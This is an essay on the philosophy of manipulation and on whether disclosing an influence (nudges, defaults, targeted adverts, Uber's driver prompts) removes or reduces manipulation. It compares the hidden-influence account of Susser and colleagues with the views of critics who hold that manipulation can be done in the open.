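# Disclosure of influence as a safeguard against manipulation

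## What it means to disclose an influence

Disclosing an influence means telling people that someone is trying to steer them, and often also who, how and towards what. Magazines mark paid articles as advertising, doctors declare the fees they take from drug companies, and some companies tell customers when they are talking to a machine. Many such practices rest on the theory that influence cannot manipulate people when it is out in the open, or at least manipulates them much less. The theory is plausible, but philosophers and experimenters have found reasons to doubt it.

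*Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) describes a driver's licence application that adds applicants to the organ donor register unless they tick a box to opt out. The designers chose this layout because it registers more donors than a form that makes people tick a box to join. Suppose the licensing agency prints a few lines beside the box: "We will register you unless you tick here. People tend to stay with whatever happens automatically, and we set the form up this way because we want more donors."

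With the notice added, the box is in the same place, opting out still takes one stroke of a pen, and an applicant in a hurry still ends up on the register. But an applicant who reads the notice now knows something about the form and the people who designed it. It is less obvious than it seems that this knowledge protects her from anything.

### The basic terms

Influence is anything one party does that changes what another party, the target, believes, wants or chooses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define persuasion as offering reasons that the target can think about and evaluate, and coercion as constraining the target's options until only the coercer's choice makes sense. Both usually happen in plain view. In a mugging, for example, the victim already knows about the threat, so the mugger has nothing to disclose.

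Manipulation is a wrongful kind of influence that is neither honest persuasion nor force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on yours) among the tactics commonly called manipulation. Theories disagree about what these tactics have in common, but most fall into three rough families, which hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, that it tricks the target, or that it applies pressure short of force. "Wrongful" means only that there is something to be said against it, so an interrogator who plays on a bomber's feelings to find the bomb may be manipulating and still be right to do so. Not every influence between argument and force is manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview sways the interviewer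 while giving very little evidence of what the candidate is like on other days, but hardly anyone considers it wrong.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without banning any of them or changing their price. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term, and a common example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, so the licence form is a nudge that works through a default. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues think that nutrition labels are not, and that the cafeteria's food placement plausibly is, though it may be justified.

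An optimiser is a system or organisation that searches many possible actions for those that score best on a goal. One example is a fundraising team that tries forty versions of a donation page and keeps whichever brings in the most money. Another is the software behind the digital interfaces that Susser and colleagues describe, which uses data about each user to configure what that user sees and keeps learning with every interaction.

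### Four questions to ask of a disclosure

People can agree that an influencer should be "transparent" and still want different things. Some care about the target's autonomy, and others about whether citizens can scrutinise their government. Michaelsen (2024) points out in *Transparency and nudging* that these aims may call for revealing different details. It helps to ask what a disclosure reveals, when, to whom, and who writes it.

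Identity disclosure tells the target who or what is addressing them, for example that it is an AI. Sponsor disclosure names whoever is paying. Purpose disclosure tells the target that someone is steering them and towards what, and mechanism disclosure explains how the influence works. An influencer can also disclose instructions, such as a salesperson's script or the text a company has given its chatbot. The licensing agency's notice discloses the purpose and outlines the mechanism. It omits why the agency wants more donors and why it chose a default over, say, a publicity campaign. Michaelsen counts both among the things transparency could mean.

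De Marco and Douglas divide the same material differently, into facts about the environment (registration is the default), facts about effects (the default makes people more likely to register) and facts about the nudger (someone set the default knowing this, in order to get donors). A form that says only "you will join the register unless you tick this box" can look open, but it states only the environmental fact, which a careful reader already knew. Michaelsen proposes that a disclosure meant to counter manipulation should tell the chooser at least that a nudge is present and what it aims at, and this form tells them neither.

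Explaining how an influence works is the hardest part of a disclosure to write honestly. *Framing the Default* gives three explanations of why people stay with defaults: switching takes effort, the default looks like a recommendation, and people often prefer to keep things as they are. Each would call for a different notice, since an applicant who keeps the default out of laziness needs different information from one who has mistaken the layout for medical advice. In *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, Ivanković and Engelen (2019) relay a related caution from the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff that behavioural studies often show that a change in surroundings shifts behaviour without showing how. The agency can truthfully say that defaults influence choices, but it may not know why this default influences a particular applicant.

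Disclosures also differ in how specific they are. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes announcing a type of influence from announcing each instance of it. A government could declare once that it uses defaults to raise donor numbers, or it could label the default on each form. A general declaration is little use against subliminal images, because people who have heard it still couldn't spot one. Ivanković and Engelen think it absurd to attach a notification to every nudge when some arrangement of choices is often unavoidable, and they note that nobody asks this of laws or taxes, which are in the background of most decisions. Bovens, who suspects that nudges "work best in the dark", settles for a middle position in which a watchful person could identify the nudge and the intention behind it, even without a label.

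What people can do with a disclosure depends on when they receive it. Ivanković and Engelen give the example of fake potholes painted on a road, which a driver recognizes as fake only after braking. They treat defaults in contracts as similar, because people often discover a default only when its consequences arrive. The agency's notice reaches applicants while they are choosing. A letter six months later would be a debriefing, which means telling people after the event how someone influenced them. It would help only those who could still leave the register and would go to the trouble. Debriefing can also serve as a warning, since a driver who has braked for one painted pothole may expect it next time. But she may still be fooled by another on a different road, and people may make some choices, like buying a house, only once.

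An influence can be disclosed to people other than those it targets. Thaler and Sunstein adopt a publicity principle that forbids a government to select any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. De Marco and Douglas observe that a government can satisfy this principle without telling anyone anything. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch therefore ask that governments inform people, and Sunstein has since proposed opening nudges to public comment before they take effect. An agency could also open its files only to an inspector. Under any of these arrangements, an applicant at the counter may never have heard that defaults affect people's choices. In an OECD survey of people who apply behavioural science to public policy, few of the 60 who answered the question believed that their audience knew about it, and only about a third of respondents' teams published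 their work externally.

The influencer usually writes the notice, and the notice is itself an influence. Michaelsen calls the combination of nudge and notice a "double nudge" and cites a disclosure from the research literature that assured people that going along would guarantee the researchers could meet their objectives. Even the sign that Bovens drafts for a cafeteria is partly persuasion. It tells customers that the early items in the line are the healthy ones, that people tend to take early items, and that the management arranged things this way to help the many customers who are trying to lose weight. All of that may be true, but a customer who read it would find it hard to feel quite free to take the cake. A regulator could dictate the wording instead, which would remove the slant, but the standard text might not fit any particular case.

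### Notice and uptake

Uptake means that the target notices, understands and uses what the influencer disclosed. It differs from notice, which requires only that the words were there. Michaelsen recommends calling a nudge "disclosed" rather than "transparent" when nobody has checked whether the choosers understood. De Marco and Douglas similarly distinguish forms of transparency that depend on what the nudger reveals, or would be willing to reveal, from forms that depend on what the target knows, or could easily learn.

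People can recognise an influence without being told about it, and can overlook one that has been disclosed. De Marco and Douglas imagine Cass Sunstein walking into a cafeteria with the salad at eye level. He would need no sign to work out why it is there. Political donations in the United States illustrate the second case. In an NPR programme that LAist carries, a researcher who had studied campaign websites reports that about half of the top Republicans used a pre-ticked box that made a gift repeat every week unless the donor noticed it; Democrats did so less. The box was visible on the page. Yet bank staff who handled fraud claims told the New York Times, in an investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, that cases involving the donation site WinRed made up as much as 1 to 3 per cent of their workload at their peak. People who report a payment as fraud presumably do not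 know that they agreed to it.

Uptake can fail at any of its stages. The applicant for a licence may never look at the lines beside the box because she is looking for the place to sign. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, name limited attention and motivated attention (the tendency to look where one would like to look) among the reasons why disclosure rules can achieve less than intended, or even the opposite. *Tmi?*, a review of work critical of mandated disclosure, reports the argument that each additional disclosure reduces the attention people pay. An applicant who does read the lines may mistake them for a recommendation. Use is the most demanding stage, and a well-written notice does not guarantee it. An applicant can understand that defaults influence people in general and still be unable to tell how strongly this one is influencing her, or what she would have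 chosen on a form without it.

### Three things a disclosure might change

A disclosure might change what the target does, what the target thinks of the influencer, and whether the influence is wrong. These are separate effects. Suppose three applicants read and understand the agency's notice. Anna had always meant to donate, so she stays on the register, but she dislikes the tactic and trusts the agency a little less. Ben had never considered the matter. After reading the notice he thinks it over and opts out, but he thinks no worse of the agency. Carl stays on the register, and his opinion of the agency doesn't change.

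None of this settles whether the agency wronged them. If the wrong was keeping applicants ignorant, the notice has removed it for all three. But if the agency was wrong to exploit people's inertia to fill a register, it is still exploiting Carl's, now with his knowledge. Ivanković and Engelen report this as a standing objection to Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging. The objection is that manipulation can be wrong even when it is transparent, so disclosing it does not make it right.

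Behaviour that doesn't change after a disclosure is especially hard to interpret. Ivanković and Engelen offer two explanations: people may regard the influencer's goals as legitimate, or they may be unable to resist the nudge easily even when they know about it. A third is that they never took in the disclosure. Only the first explanation should reassure anyone. When compliance drops, Ivanković and Engelen infer that people probably found the nudge contrary to their own goals, and they consider its loss of effect a good thing. That seems right in most cases, though they also acknowledge that people sometimes resist only because they resent the attempt to influence them.

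Disclosure can also change how an influence works without changing its result. Ivanković and Engelen describe a letter from the tax office stating that 90 per cent of citizens have already filed. One reader pays out of a reflex to conform. Another pays because she thinks it fair to do so only if most people do, and she takes the figure as evidence that they do. If a notice disclosing the influence moves readers from the first response to the second, revenue will stay the same, but this will be a great improvement for anyone who objects to bypassing people's judgment.

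### Where the disagreement lies

Writers on manipulation take four main positions on what disclosure can do about it. Susser and colleagues defend the hidden-influence account, which holds that influence is manipulative only if the target is unaware of it or of how it works, so a disclosure that the target really understood would end the manipulation. Opponents answer that manipulation can be open, as when a guilt trip works on someone who sees what is happening. A third position, the endorsement test, holds that influence is acceptable if the target would approve of it on learning the facts. Beraldo and Karpus (2021), in *Nudging to donate organs*, examine a similar principle, "as judged by themselves", as a justification for donor defaults. The fourth position is that disclosure mainly serves public scrutiny, and so can be effective even if no target reads it. Loewenstein and colleagues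 give this view some support. They write that in many cases disclosure has little effect on the people who receive it but a considerable effect on the behaviour of those who must provide it, sometimes for the worse.

All four positions are easiest to assess when the influencer doesn't change its methods. The licensing agency chose one layout and one notice and changed neither. An optimiser under the same duty could vary the notice's wording, timing and typeface, as well as the messages shown alongside it, and keep whichever combination satisfied the rule while losing the fewest donors. Nobody would have to intend to mislead, because the search would favour notices that people skim past, or that make them more willing to comply, if those notices kept more donors. How far a duty to disclose constrains an optimiser depends a good deal on whether the duty is to give notice, which the optimiser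 controls, or to achieve uptake, which somebody else would have to measure.

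## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

According to the hidden-influence account, manipulation is influence that the target is unaware of or doesn't understand. If so, disclosure seems the obvious safeguard. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes the fullest case for this view, and much of the view's appeal comes from the paper's comparison of manipulation with more open ways of influencing people.

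### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Someone can influence a person's decision by changing the person's options or by changing how the person understands them. Susser and colleagues give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts should bring more commissions. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, since she appeals openly to what her staff already want and leaves the decision to them. She can also threaten to fire anyone who won't stay late, which is coercion. Even coercion relies on the staff's ability to decide. They have to understand the threat for it to work, and afterwards they can explain why they stayed.

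Suppose instead that the manager has no authority to fire anyone. Her staff know that she is influencing them, but they are wrong about how, and they would probably decide differently if they knew the facts. This is manipulation by deception, but other kinds need no false statements. A manipulator can mention something that a partner already feels guilty about, or frame true information so that it misleads. According to Susser and colleagues, all these methods steer the target's decision without the target understanding what is going on. People feel played when this happens to them, whereas coercion makes them feel used.

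The philosopher Robert Noggle had proposed a different common element. On his theory, a manipulator pushes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal: a belief should be true, a desire should be for something worth wanting, and an emotion should fit the situation. Susser and colleagues answer with two cases in which you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends who want company parade the finest martinis in front of you, and you give in. In the second, friends who know that you worry about your weight share articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting you to see them, and you stay sober. The first group led you to a worse decision and the second to a better one, yet Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated you, because in the first case you knew what your friends were doing and could resist it like any other temptation.

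The second case is a good counterexample to Noggle's theory. The first is less convincing, since plenty of people would call those friends manipulative too. Susser and colleagues reply that a temptation you cannot resist is coercion, and one you can resist but don't is just a bad reason. Philosophers who think a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden reject this reply. The reply rests on the claim that once you know someone is trying to get you to do something, that fact becomes, as Susser and colleagues write, "a regular part of how you make up your mind". This claim is partly psychological, and the case for disclosure depends on it.

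One of the best arguments for the view comes from a critic of it, Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*. If an influence is open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if the target goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion. Open manipulation therefore seems impossible. Hiddenness solves the problem, since the target of a hidden influence can act willingly and still have a complaint. Klenk nevertheless thinks that the view is false, and proposes carelessness as the feature common to all manipulation.

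The definition also separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is justified. Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently" engage the target's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that deciding what counts as "sufficiently" requires a value judgment. If it is right to trick a kidnapper, then presumably the trick engaged his reflection as much as it ought to have, so it would not be manipulation on Sunstein's definition. On their definition, it would be justified manipulation.

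### Goodin and Ware

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation as power that someone exercises deceptively and against the "putative will" of its targets. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) explains putative will as the decision that the target would have made without the manipulation. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a summary of Goodin's book, lists four strategies of political lying that Goodin identified: outright lies, secrecy, propaganda (which may be accurate but incomplete) and information overload. Overload is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent manipulation by providing more information, because an influencer can also hide a fact by burying it among others.

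In *The Concept of Manipulation*, Ware (1981) reached a similar view independently. He learned of Goodin's book only after submitting his article. Noggle sets out Ware's four conditions for saying that A manipulated B. A must change what B values or chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it. A must do so by restricting or "structuring" B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information. B must either not know or not understand how A affects the choice. Finally, people would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results.

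Ware illustrates a case that fails the third condition with a parent who complains that her child "really knows how to manipulate both his parents" but admits that she saw what he was up to. Ware thinks she is misusing the word. The child may have blackmailed her emotionally, but she understood what was happening, so she cannot claim manipulation as an excuse for giving in. If Ware is right, a disclosure that the target understands also takes away the target's excuse. It need not reduce the influencer's blame, since Ware does not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between the parties.

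Goodin's definition requires that the manipulator make the target act differently from how they otherwise would have. Susser and colleagues drop this requirement. They count secretly steering someone towards a choice as manipulation even if that person would have made the same choice anyway, because of what the steering does to the process of choosing. Ware's view is similar. He allows that people may approve of the result of manipulation, or even want it to happen to them, but denies that they approve of the process.

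### Why hiding an influence harms its target

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms the target's autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. They divide autonomy into competency, the ability to think a choice through and act on the result, and authenticity, the ability to endorse one's reasons as one's own. Hidden influence damages both. People cannot deliberate competently about a situation if they don't know that someone has arranged it to move them, and they cannot endorse reasons that they don't know they are acting on. Autonomy doesn't require people to reflect on every decision, but they should be able to give a rough account of why they acted if asked. After a hidden influence, that account is likely to leave out something important.

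On this view, well-meant manipulation also does harm. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all their life and finds one day that it is gone. This person would be happy, but perhaps also confused and suspicious. The harm can still be worth accepting, as when an interrogator plays on a bomber's feelings.

### Four things that can be hidden

Sunstein doubts that hiddenness can define manipulation, because it is unclear what an influencer would have to disclose. Susser and colleagues think that a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets need not also explain the psychology that makes them effective. People rely on assumptions that are usually right, and the average smoker can work out that health officials want her to quit and that the picture is there partly to disgust and frighten her. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to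 introduce the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense, and the public would be right to feel manipulated.

Calling an influence "hidden" can mean that the influencer conceals its existence, its source, its aim, or how it works. The smoker in the example knows that someone is influencing her and roughly how the picture works, but she is wrong about who is behind it and what they want.

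Theories of manipulation differ over which of these matter. Ware's third condition covers the mechanism, since it can be met when B doesn't understand how A is affecting the choice. Other theorists care only about the aim. Noggle describes two recent accounts of this kind, on which influence in full view can still be manipulative as long as the manipulator hides or can deny the intention behind it. Susser and colleagues seem to accept that hiding any of the four can be enough, provided it defeats assumptions the target would normally rely on.

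Susser and colleagues' definition strictly requires only that the influence be hidden. Exploiting a vulnerability is a way to make hidden influence work, and targeting makes it more effective and more worrying. Some vulnerabilities are common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Others come from a person's social position or individual history. The philosopher Joel Rudinow observed in 1978 that people conceal their weaknesses, so few would-be manipulators know enough to exploit them. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance has removed this limit. Surveillance has also made disclosure harder to write, because a notice such as "We personalise what you see" is true of every user but doesn't identify the weakness the company found in each one.

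Showing that a particular person was manipulated requires evidence about that person's thinking, which is rarely available. Susser and colleagues therefore assess manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Their account counts an influence as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it, but an optimiser may find a covert influence by trial and error, without anyone choosing it. Assessing practices helps with this difficulty, because it is easier to judge whether the optimiser's owners should have expected the influence than whether they intended it. Goodin had a related worry about politics, where he thought the most troublesome manipulation tends to be "impersonal and self-perpetuating".

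### Three digital cases

In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to a leaked strategy document, Facebook could monitor posts and pictures in real time to work out when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and that advertisers could use this to time their adverts. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it offered such targeting. Susser and colleagues say that the practice is undoubtedly manipulative and that the only question is whether Facebook engaged in it. A girl who sees such an advert knows that it is an advert, which brand placed it and that the brand wants her money, but she doesn't know why it has appeared now. For the influence to be no longer hidden, someone would have to tell her that software had inferred from her posts that she felt worthless and had picked this moment for that reason.

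Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, worked on the 2016 American presidential election. It obtained data from a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand Facebook users took and, through them, from their friends' accounts, possibly 87 million in all. The company said it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and choose messages to match. A voter who saw one of its adverts could usually tell which candidate it favoured. She had little chance of knowing that the campaign had fitted the message to her, which trait it had used to do so, or that the data might have come from a friend's quiz. She would have to learn all of this before the influence was no longer hidden.

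Susser and colleagues are less clear about whether the adverts worked. They say that some effect seems "incontrovertible", but also that its extent remains a mystery. On their account, an attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, so the evidence supports calling the advertising a manipulative practice, but not a claim about how many voters it manipulated.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, says its drivers are independent contractors, so it has to influence them where an employer might give orders. It used to show them a colour-coded map of demand with the exact surge premium, the extra pay for driving in a busy area. According to research quoted in *Invisible Influence* (Susser 2019), Uber kept the colours but removed the premiums in October 2015. Drivers had learned that red meant extra pay, but the map now mixed current demand with predictions. They knew that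 the map came from Uber and that Uber wanted them on the road. But to end the hiding, Uber would have had to restore the premiums or mark which areas were only forecasts.

Susser and colleagues call the map clearly manipulative, but they conclude that another of Uber's methods was not manipulative. Drivers who tried to log off might see a message such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's tendency to keep going until they reach a goal, but Susser and colleagues consider it neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would think differently if Uber secretly set the figure to match the driver's upcoming bills.

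The table shows which facts a typical target would lack in each case.

| Influence | That it exists | Whose it is | Its aim | Its mechanism | Verdict of Susser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' posts about calories | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | manipulative |
| Health warnings secretly bought by the alcohol lobby | open | hidden | hidden | open | manipulative |
| Adverts timed to a teenager's low mood | open | open | open | hidden | manipulative |
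| Adverts matched to a voter's personality | open | open | open | hidden | manipulative |
| Demand map without prices | open | open | open | hidden | manipulative |
| "$10 away" message | open | open | open | partly hidden | not manipulative |

If only the existence of an influence mattered, the friends' posts would be the one case of manipulation here. If its source and aim mattered too, the health warnings would join them. The three digital practices count as manipulative only if hiding the mechanism is enough. (One could also say that targeting a teenager's mood is a separate influence, whose very existence is hidden from her, but she would need to learn the same fact either way.)

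Yet if people had to understand the mechanism fully, the account would count far too much influence as manipulation. A driver who has never heard of the research on goals doesn't fully understand the "$10 away" message, and most smokers couldn't explain the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues therefore need to require only a rough understanding, but they don't say exactly how rough it can be.

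A label that says "advertisement" and names the sponsor discloses identity and implies the purpose. It would work well against adverts that pose as something else, such as one that Susser describes in a fitness app, where a $40 sleep programme appeared among "10 Healthy Work Habits". It would have done almost nothing in the three digital cases, which call for mechanism disclosure.

### From hiddenness to disclosure

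If all manipulation is hidden, then an influence that is not hidden is not manipulation. Anyone who wants to use disclosure as a safeguard must also claim that disclosing an influence stops it from being hidden, and that nothing else is wrong with the influence.

For the first claim to hold, the target has to be aware of the influence while choosing. People usually discover manipulation afterwards, which is when they feel played. Learning about the influence long beforehand may not help either. Susser and colleagues compare digital technology to a pair of glasses, which people look through and forget about. Even users who understand how an app collects and analyses data probably rarely think about it while using the app. They could explain targeted advertising to a friend and still not have it in mind when an advert appears.

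The two 2019 articles by Susser and colleagues differ by one word in a way that matters for a notice nobody reads. The shorter article describes a covert influence as one that people aren't aware of *and* couldn't easily become aware of if they tried. A licence applicant who ignores the agency's lines beside the box could easily have become aware of the influence, so by this definition it was not covert. The longer article requires that the target is unaware *or* that the influence thwarts the target's capacity to become aware. By that definition, the influence on the applicant was hidden despite the notice, because she was unaware of it. The agency could reply that it printed the notice and so never intended to hide anything. That would be a reasonable defence unless it had chosen the wording and typeface because few people would read them.

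The second claim fails in some of Susser and colleagues' own examples. Uber lined up each driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which made it slightly easier to carry on than to stop. Drivers probably understood this. Susser and colleagues conclude that the practice was not obviously manipulative, but add that there may be other reasons to object to it. If the advert aimed at the unhappy teenager came with a full and honest explanation that she understood, the influence would no longer be hidden, but a company would still be watching a miserable fourteen-year-old's posts to make money from her misery. On the hidden-influence account this is no longer manipulation, so anyone who objects has to call it exploitation or an abuse of surveillance. Disclosure does not answer these serious objections.

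Susser and colleagues do not treat disclosure as sufficient. In their shorter article, they say that any response must include greater awareness, but that merely notifying people that they are targets won't neutralise the effects of manipulation. People would also need to understand who is manipulating them, by what strategies and why, which together cover all four of the things that can be hidden. Standard notices are unlikely to achieve this because of what Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox: a short notice leaves out relevant information, and a thorough one overwhelms the reader. Notices may still support people's autonomy without guaranteeing it. Susser and colleagues also recommend collecting less data, questioning whether personalisation is worth its drawbacks, and taking into account that people tolerate less interference in politics than in shopping.

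Writing alone, Susser calls revelation "an obvious remedy" for hidden influence. He wants firms to disclose fully that they use adaptive systems to influence people, what they intend to achieve and how the systems achieve it. He also wants designers to interrupt the smooth running of their products occasionally, so that users notice what is happening underneath. Because firms have strong incentives to work against their users, and hidden influence is so hard to detect, he would also require them to build systems that advance users' interests "beyond any doubt". The definition of manipulation as hidden influence does not imply this last requirement, which would apply even if users understood everything a firm did to them.

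## The view that manipulation can be done in the open

Several philosophers think that manipulation can be done in the open. On their view, people can know who is trying to influence them, how and for what purpose, and still rightly complain of manipulation when they give in. Manipulators often hide what they do because hiding helps, but manipulation doesn't require it. A disclosure that the target understands may therefore fail to end the manipulation, whereas it would always succeed if all manipulation were hidden.

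### Guilt trips and other open cases

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks it should. Janice cancels the trip. Mike hid nothing, but it is natural to say he manipulated her. Klenk adds that Janice may know exactly why her father is putting on this display and would probably still react the same way.

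Moti Gorin gives a nastier example, in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other sets out to make her relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, all without concealing why. After a stressful event she gives in, her work suffers, and he gets the job. Susser and colleagues held that the friends who paraded martinis weren't manipulating you, because you knew what they were doing and could resist. It is harder to say the same of the rival in Gorin's example, because he means harm and has picked the temptation she finds hardest to resist.

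Klenk's own example, which bears most directly on disclosure, concerns Zaire, an online marketer and expert in targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She had no plans for children, and she recognises the targeting and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision. If the adverts caused that doubt, no notice would have helped her, because she already knew everything an honest one could contain.

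Krstić and Saville describe a wartime case in which the targets lacked a fact about what their comrades believed, rather than about the influence itself. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The Black soldiers knew the promise was false, and the Japanese knew they knew. The plan depended on white soldiers being unsure whether their Black comrades believed the promise. Distrust spread, and the army withdrew the Black units. Telling each soldier privately that the promise was a trick would have achieved little, because the soldiers also needed to know that everyone else knew. That would have required an announcement to all of them together.

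Hiding an influence is not enough to make it manipulation either. Klenk's example is a nurse who assists at your operation and affects you without your noticing. But the nurse isn't trying to hide anything, and Susser and colleagues say manipulation requires an intention to hide, so the example shows only that unnoticed influence can be innocent. A better example is a host who quietly turns the music down so that her guests will go home. She hides her influence on purpose, but "manipulation" seems too strong a word for it. Susser and colleagues could answer that she does manipulate her guests, trivially and with good reason.

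Klenk also offers an argument that doesn't rely only on intuitions about cases. He points out that, on the hidden-influence account, an influence isn't manipulation if the target uncovers it. Suppose a car salesman asks a buyer to imagine how the buyer's colleagues will look when they see him in the more expensive model. On this account, the salesman hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer happens to see through the tactic. Klenk rejects this for three reasons. It makes whether the salesman manipulated the buyer depend on the buyer's reaction, or even on luck. It suggests that buyers who could have spotted the trick are partly at fault. And it encourages governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

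The complaint about luck is not very convincing. A poisoner whose victim doesn't drink the tea has poisoned nobody but is still guilty of trying, and Susser and colleagues can say the same of the salesman. Nor does being able to prevent a wrong make someone responsible for it, just as leaving a door unlocked doesn't make someone responsible for a burglary. The worry about governments is more serious, because a notice does give the target work to do. But it is an objection to a policy that Susser and colleagues don't favour, since they also want companies to collect less data. The case against their view therefore depends mostly on the counterexamples.

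### Whether open pressure is a different wrong

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can say that these cases involve some other wrong. Ware said this about the parent who saw what her child was up to, and Susser and colleagues hold that open pressure is either coercion or just a bad reason. Neither label fits Janice's case. Mike didn't threaten her and she was free to go, so he didn't coerce her. Calling her guilt a bad reason leaves out that her father made her feel guilty to keep her at home.

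Ordinary usage also counts against the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) recalls that his grandmother pressed his mother to visit by saying, "We'll probably die soon." His mother recognized the tactic and felt manipulated. On the hidden-influence account, she had noticed at most a failed attempt at manipulation. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Even if Wood is wrong about advertising, he seems to understand what "manipulate" means.

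Other defenders look for something hidden in the guilt trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to find it in the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that make their intentions deniable. Both proposals fit Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone. Everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants, and being able to deny wanting it wouldn't make the nagging work any better.

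A more promising reply is that Janice doesn't see how little she has to feel guilty about. She knows that Mike is making her feel guilty, but she mistakes the feeling for a fair measure of what she owes her parents. This explains why guilt trips can feel like tricks, and it suggests that it would be useful to disclose to her that she is entitled to go and that her parents will cope. But then she understands the influence and misjudges only the merits of her choice, which doesn't count as hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense. Accepting this reply therefore means giving up their account for something closer to Noggle's. The reply also fails for people who know that their guilt is undeserved and feel it anyway, as many grown-up children do.

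Someone could still reserve the word "manipulation" for hidden influence and call open tactics, such as guilt trips and nagging, "pressure". But this wouldn't help the case for disclosure, because these tactics would still be wrong even if people were told about them.

### Other definitions, and what disclosure would repair

On Noggle's 1996 theory, manipulators push people away from what the manipulators themselves see as ideals. The theory oddly implies that Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. Noggle has since revised it, and in *Manipulation* (2025) he defines manipulation as "an influence that operates by inducing the target to make a mistake". This can happen through trickery, which gets the target to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or through pressure, which gets her to act against her own better judgment by responding to a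 small downside as though it were a large one.

On Noggle's theory, disclosure works if it prevents the mistake that the manipulator is trying to cause. It should work well against false beliefs, but it can do little for a parent who buys a phone to stop a child's nagging while knowing that it is a bad idea. Some parents who give in may not be making a mistake, if peace at home is worth the price of a phone, and Noggle would then have to say that nobody manipulated them. Sunstein objects that manipulators sometimes prevent mistakes, as when a doctor manipulates a patient into having a necessary operation. He concedes that the objection is weaker if a faulty decision process also counts as a mistake.

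Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion". Barnhill adds that the shortfall must be of a kind that is typically not in the person's self-interest, or is likely not to be in the circumstances. On her account, as on Noggle's, disclosure helps when it brings the target's state of mind back up to the ideal. The self-interest condition is harder to defend because, as Sunstein points out, someone can manipulate you into giving up cigarettes, which leaves you better off.

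Barnhill has since suggested that for practical purposes it may be better to ask what people object to in an influence. Sunstein adapts six of her questions, and only one is about whether the influence is hidden. The others are about whether it plays on weaknesses, subverts self-control, fails to engage deliberation, provokes emotions that may not suit the situation, or undermines practical reasoning. A notice can change the answer to the question about hiding without changing the others. Shlomo Cohen reaches a similar position on theoretical grounds. He thinks that manipulation has no strict definition, only a cluster of typical features that includes lack of transparency. Disclosure would then make an influence less manipulative but not necessarily innocent.

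Gorin defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". On this definition, the influencer chooses a process that isn't guided by whether the target has good reason to do what the influencer wants, even if the target's own reasoning is sound. The rival in the office would keep offering drinks however strong his colleague's reasons for staying sober. Telling her so might help her resist, but the offers still wouldn't track her reasons unless he changed his method.

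Klenk's definition depends entirely on the influencer. Someone manipulates you if they aim to get you to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to you any reasons you may have for it. They would have used the method even if it had revealed none. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether the target sees the reasons. So in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) calls this the indifference view.

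On this view, disclosing an influence doesn't stop it from being manipulative, because disclosure doesn't change why the influencer chose the method. A licensing agency that picked a default because it was effective still manipulates its applicants after printing an explanation beside the box. Klenk accepts that his definition also covers much ordinary selling and a good deal of parenting. This is consistent with his view that not all manipulation is wrong, but such a broad definition is less useful to a regulator, who would still need to know which manipulation to stop.

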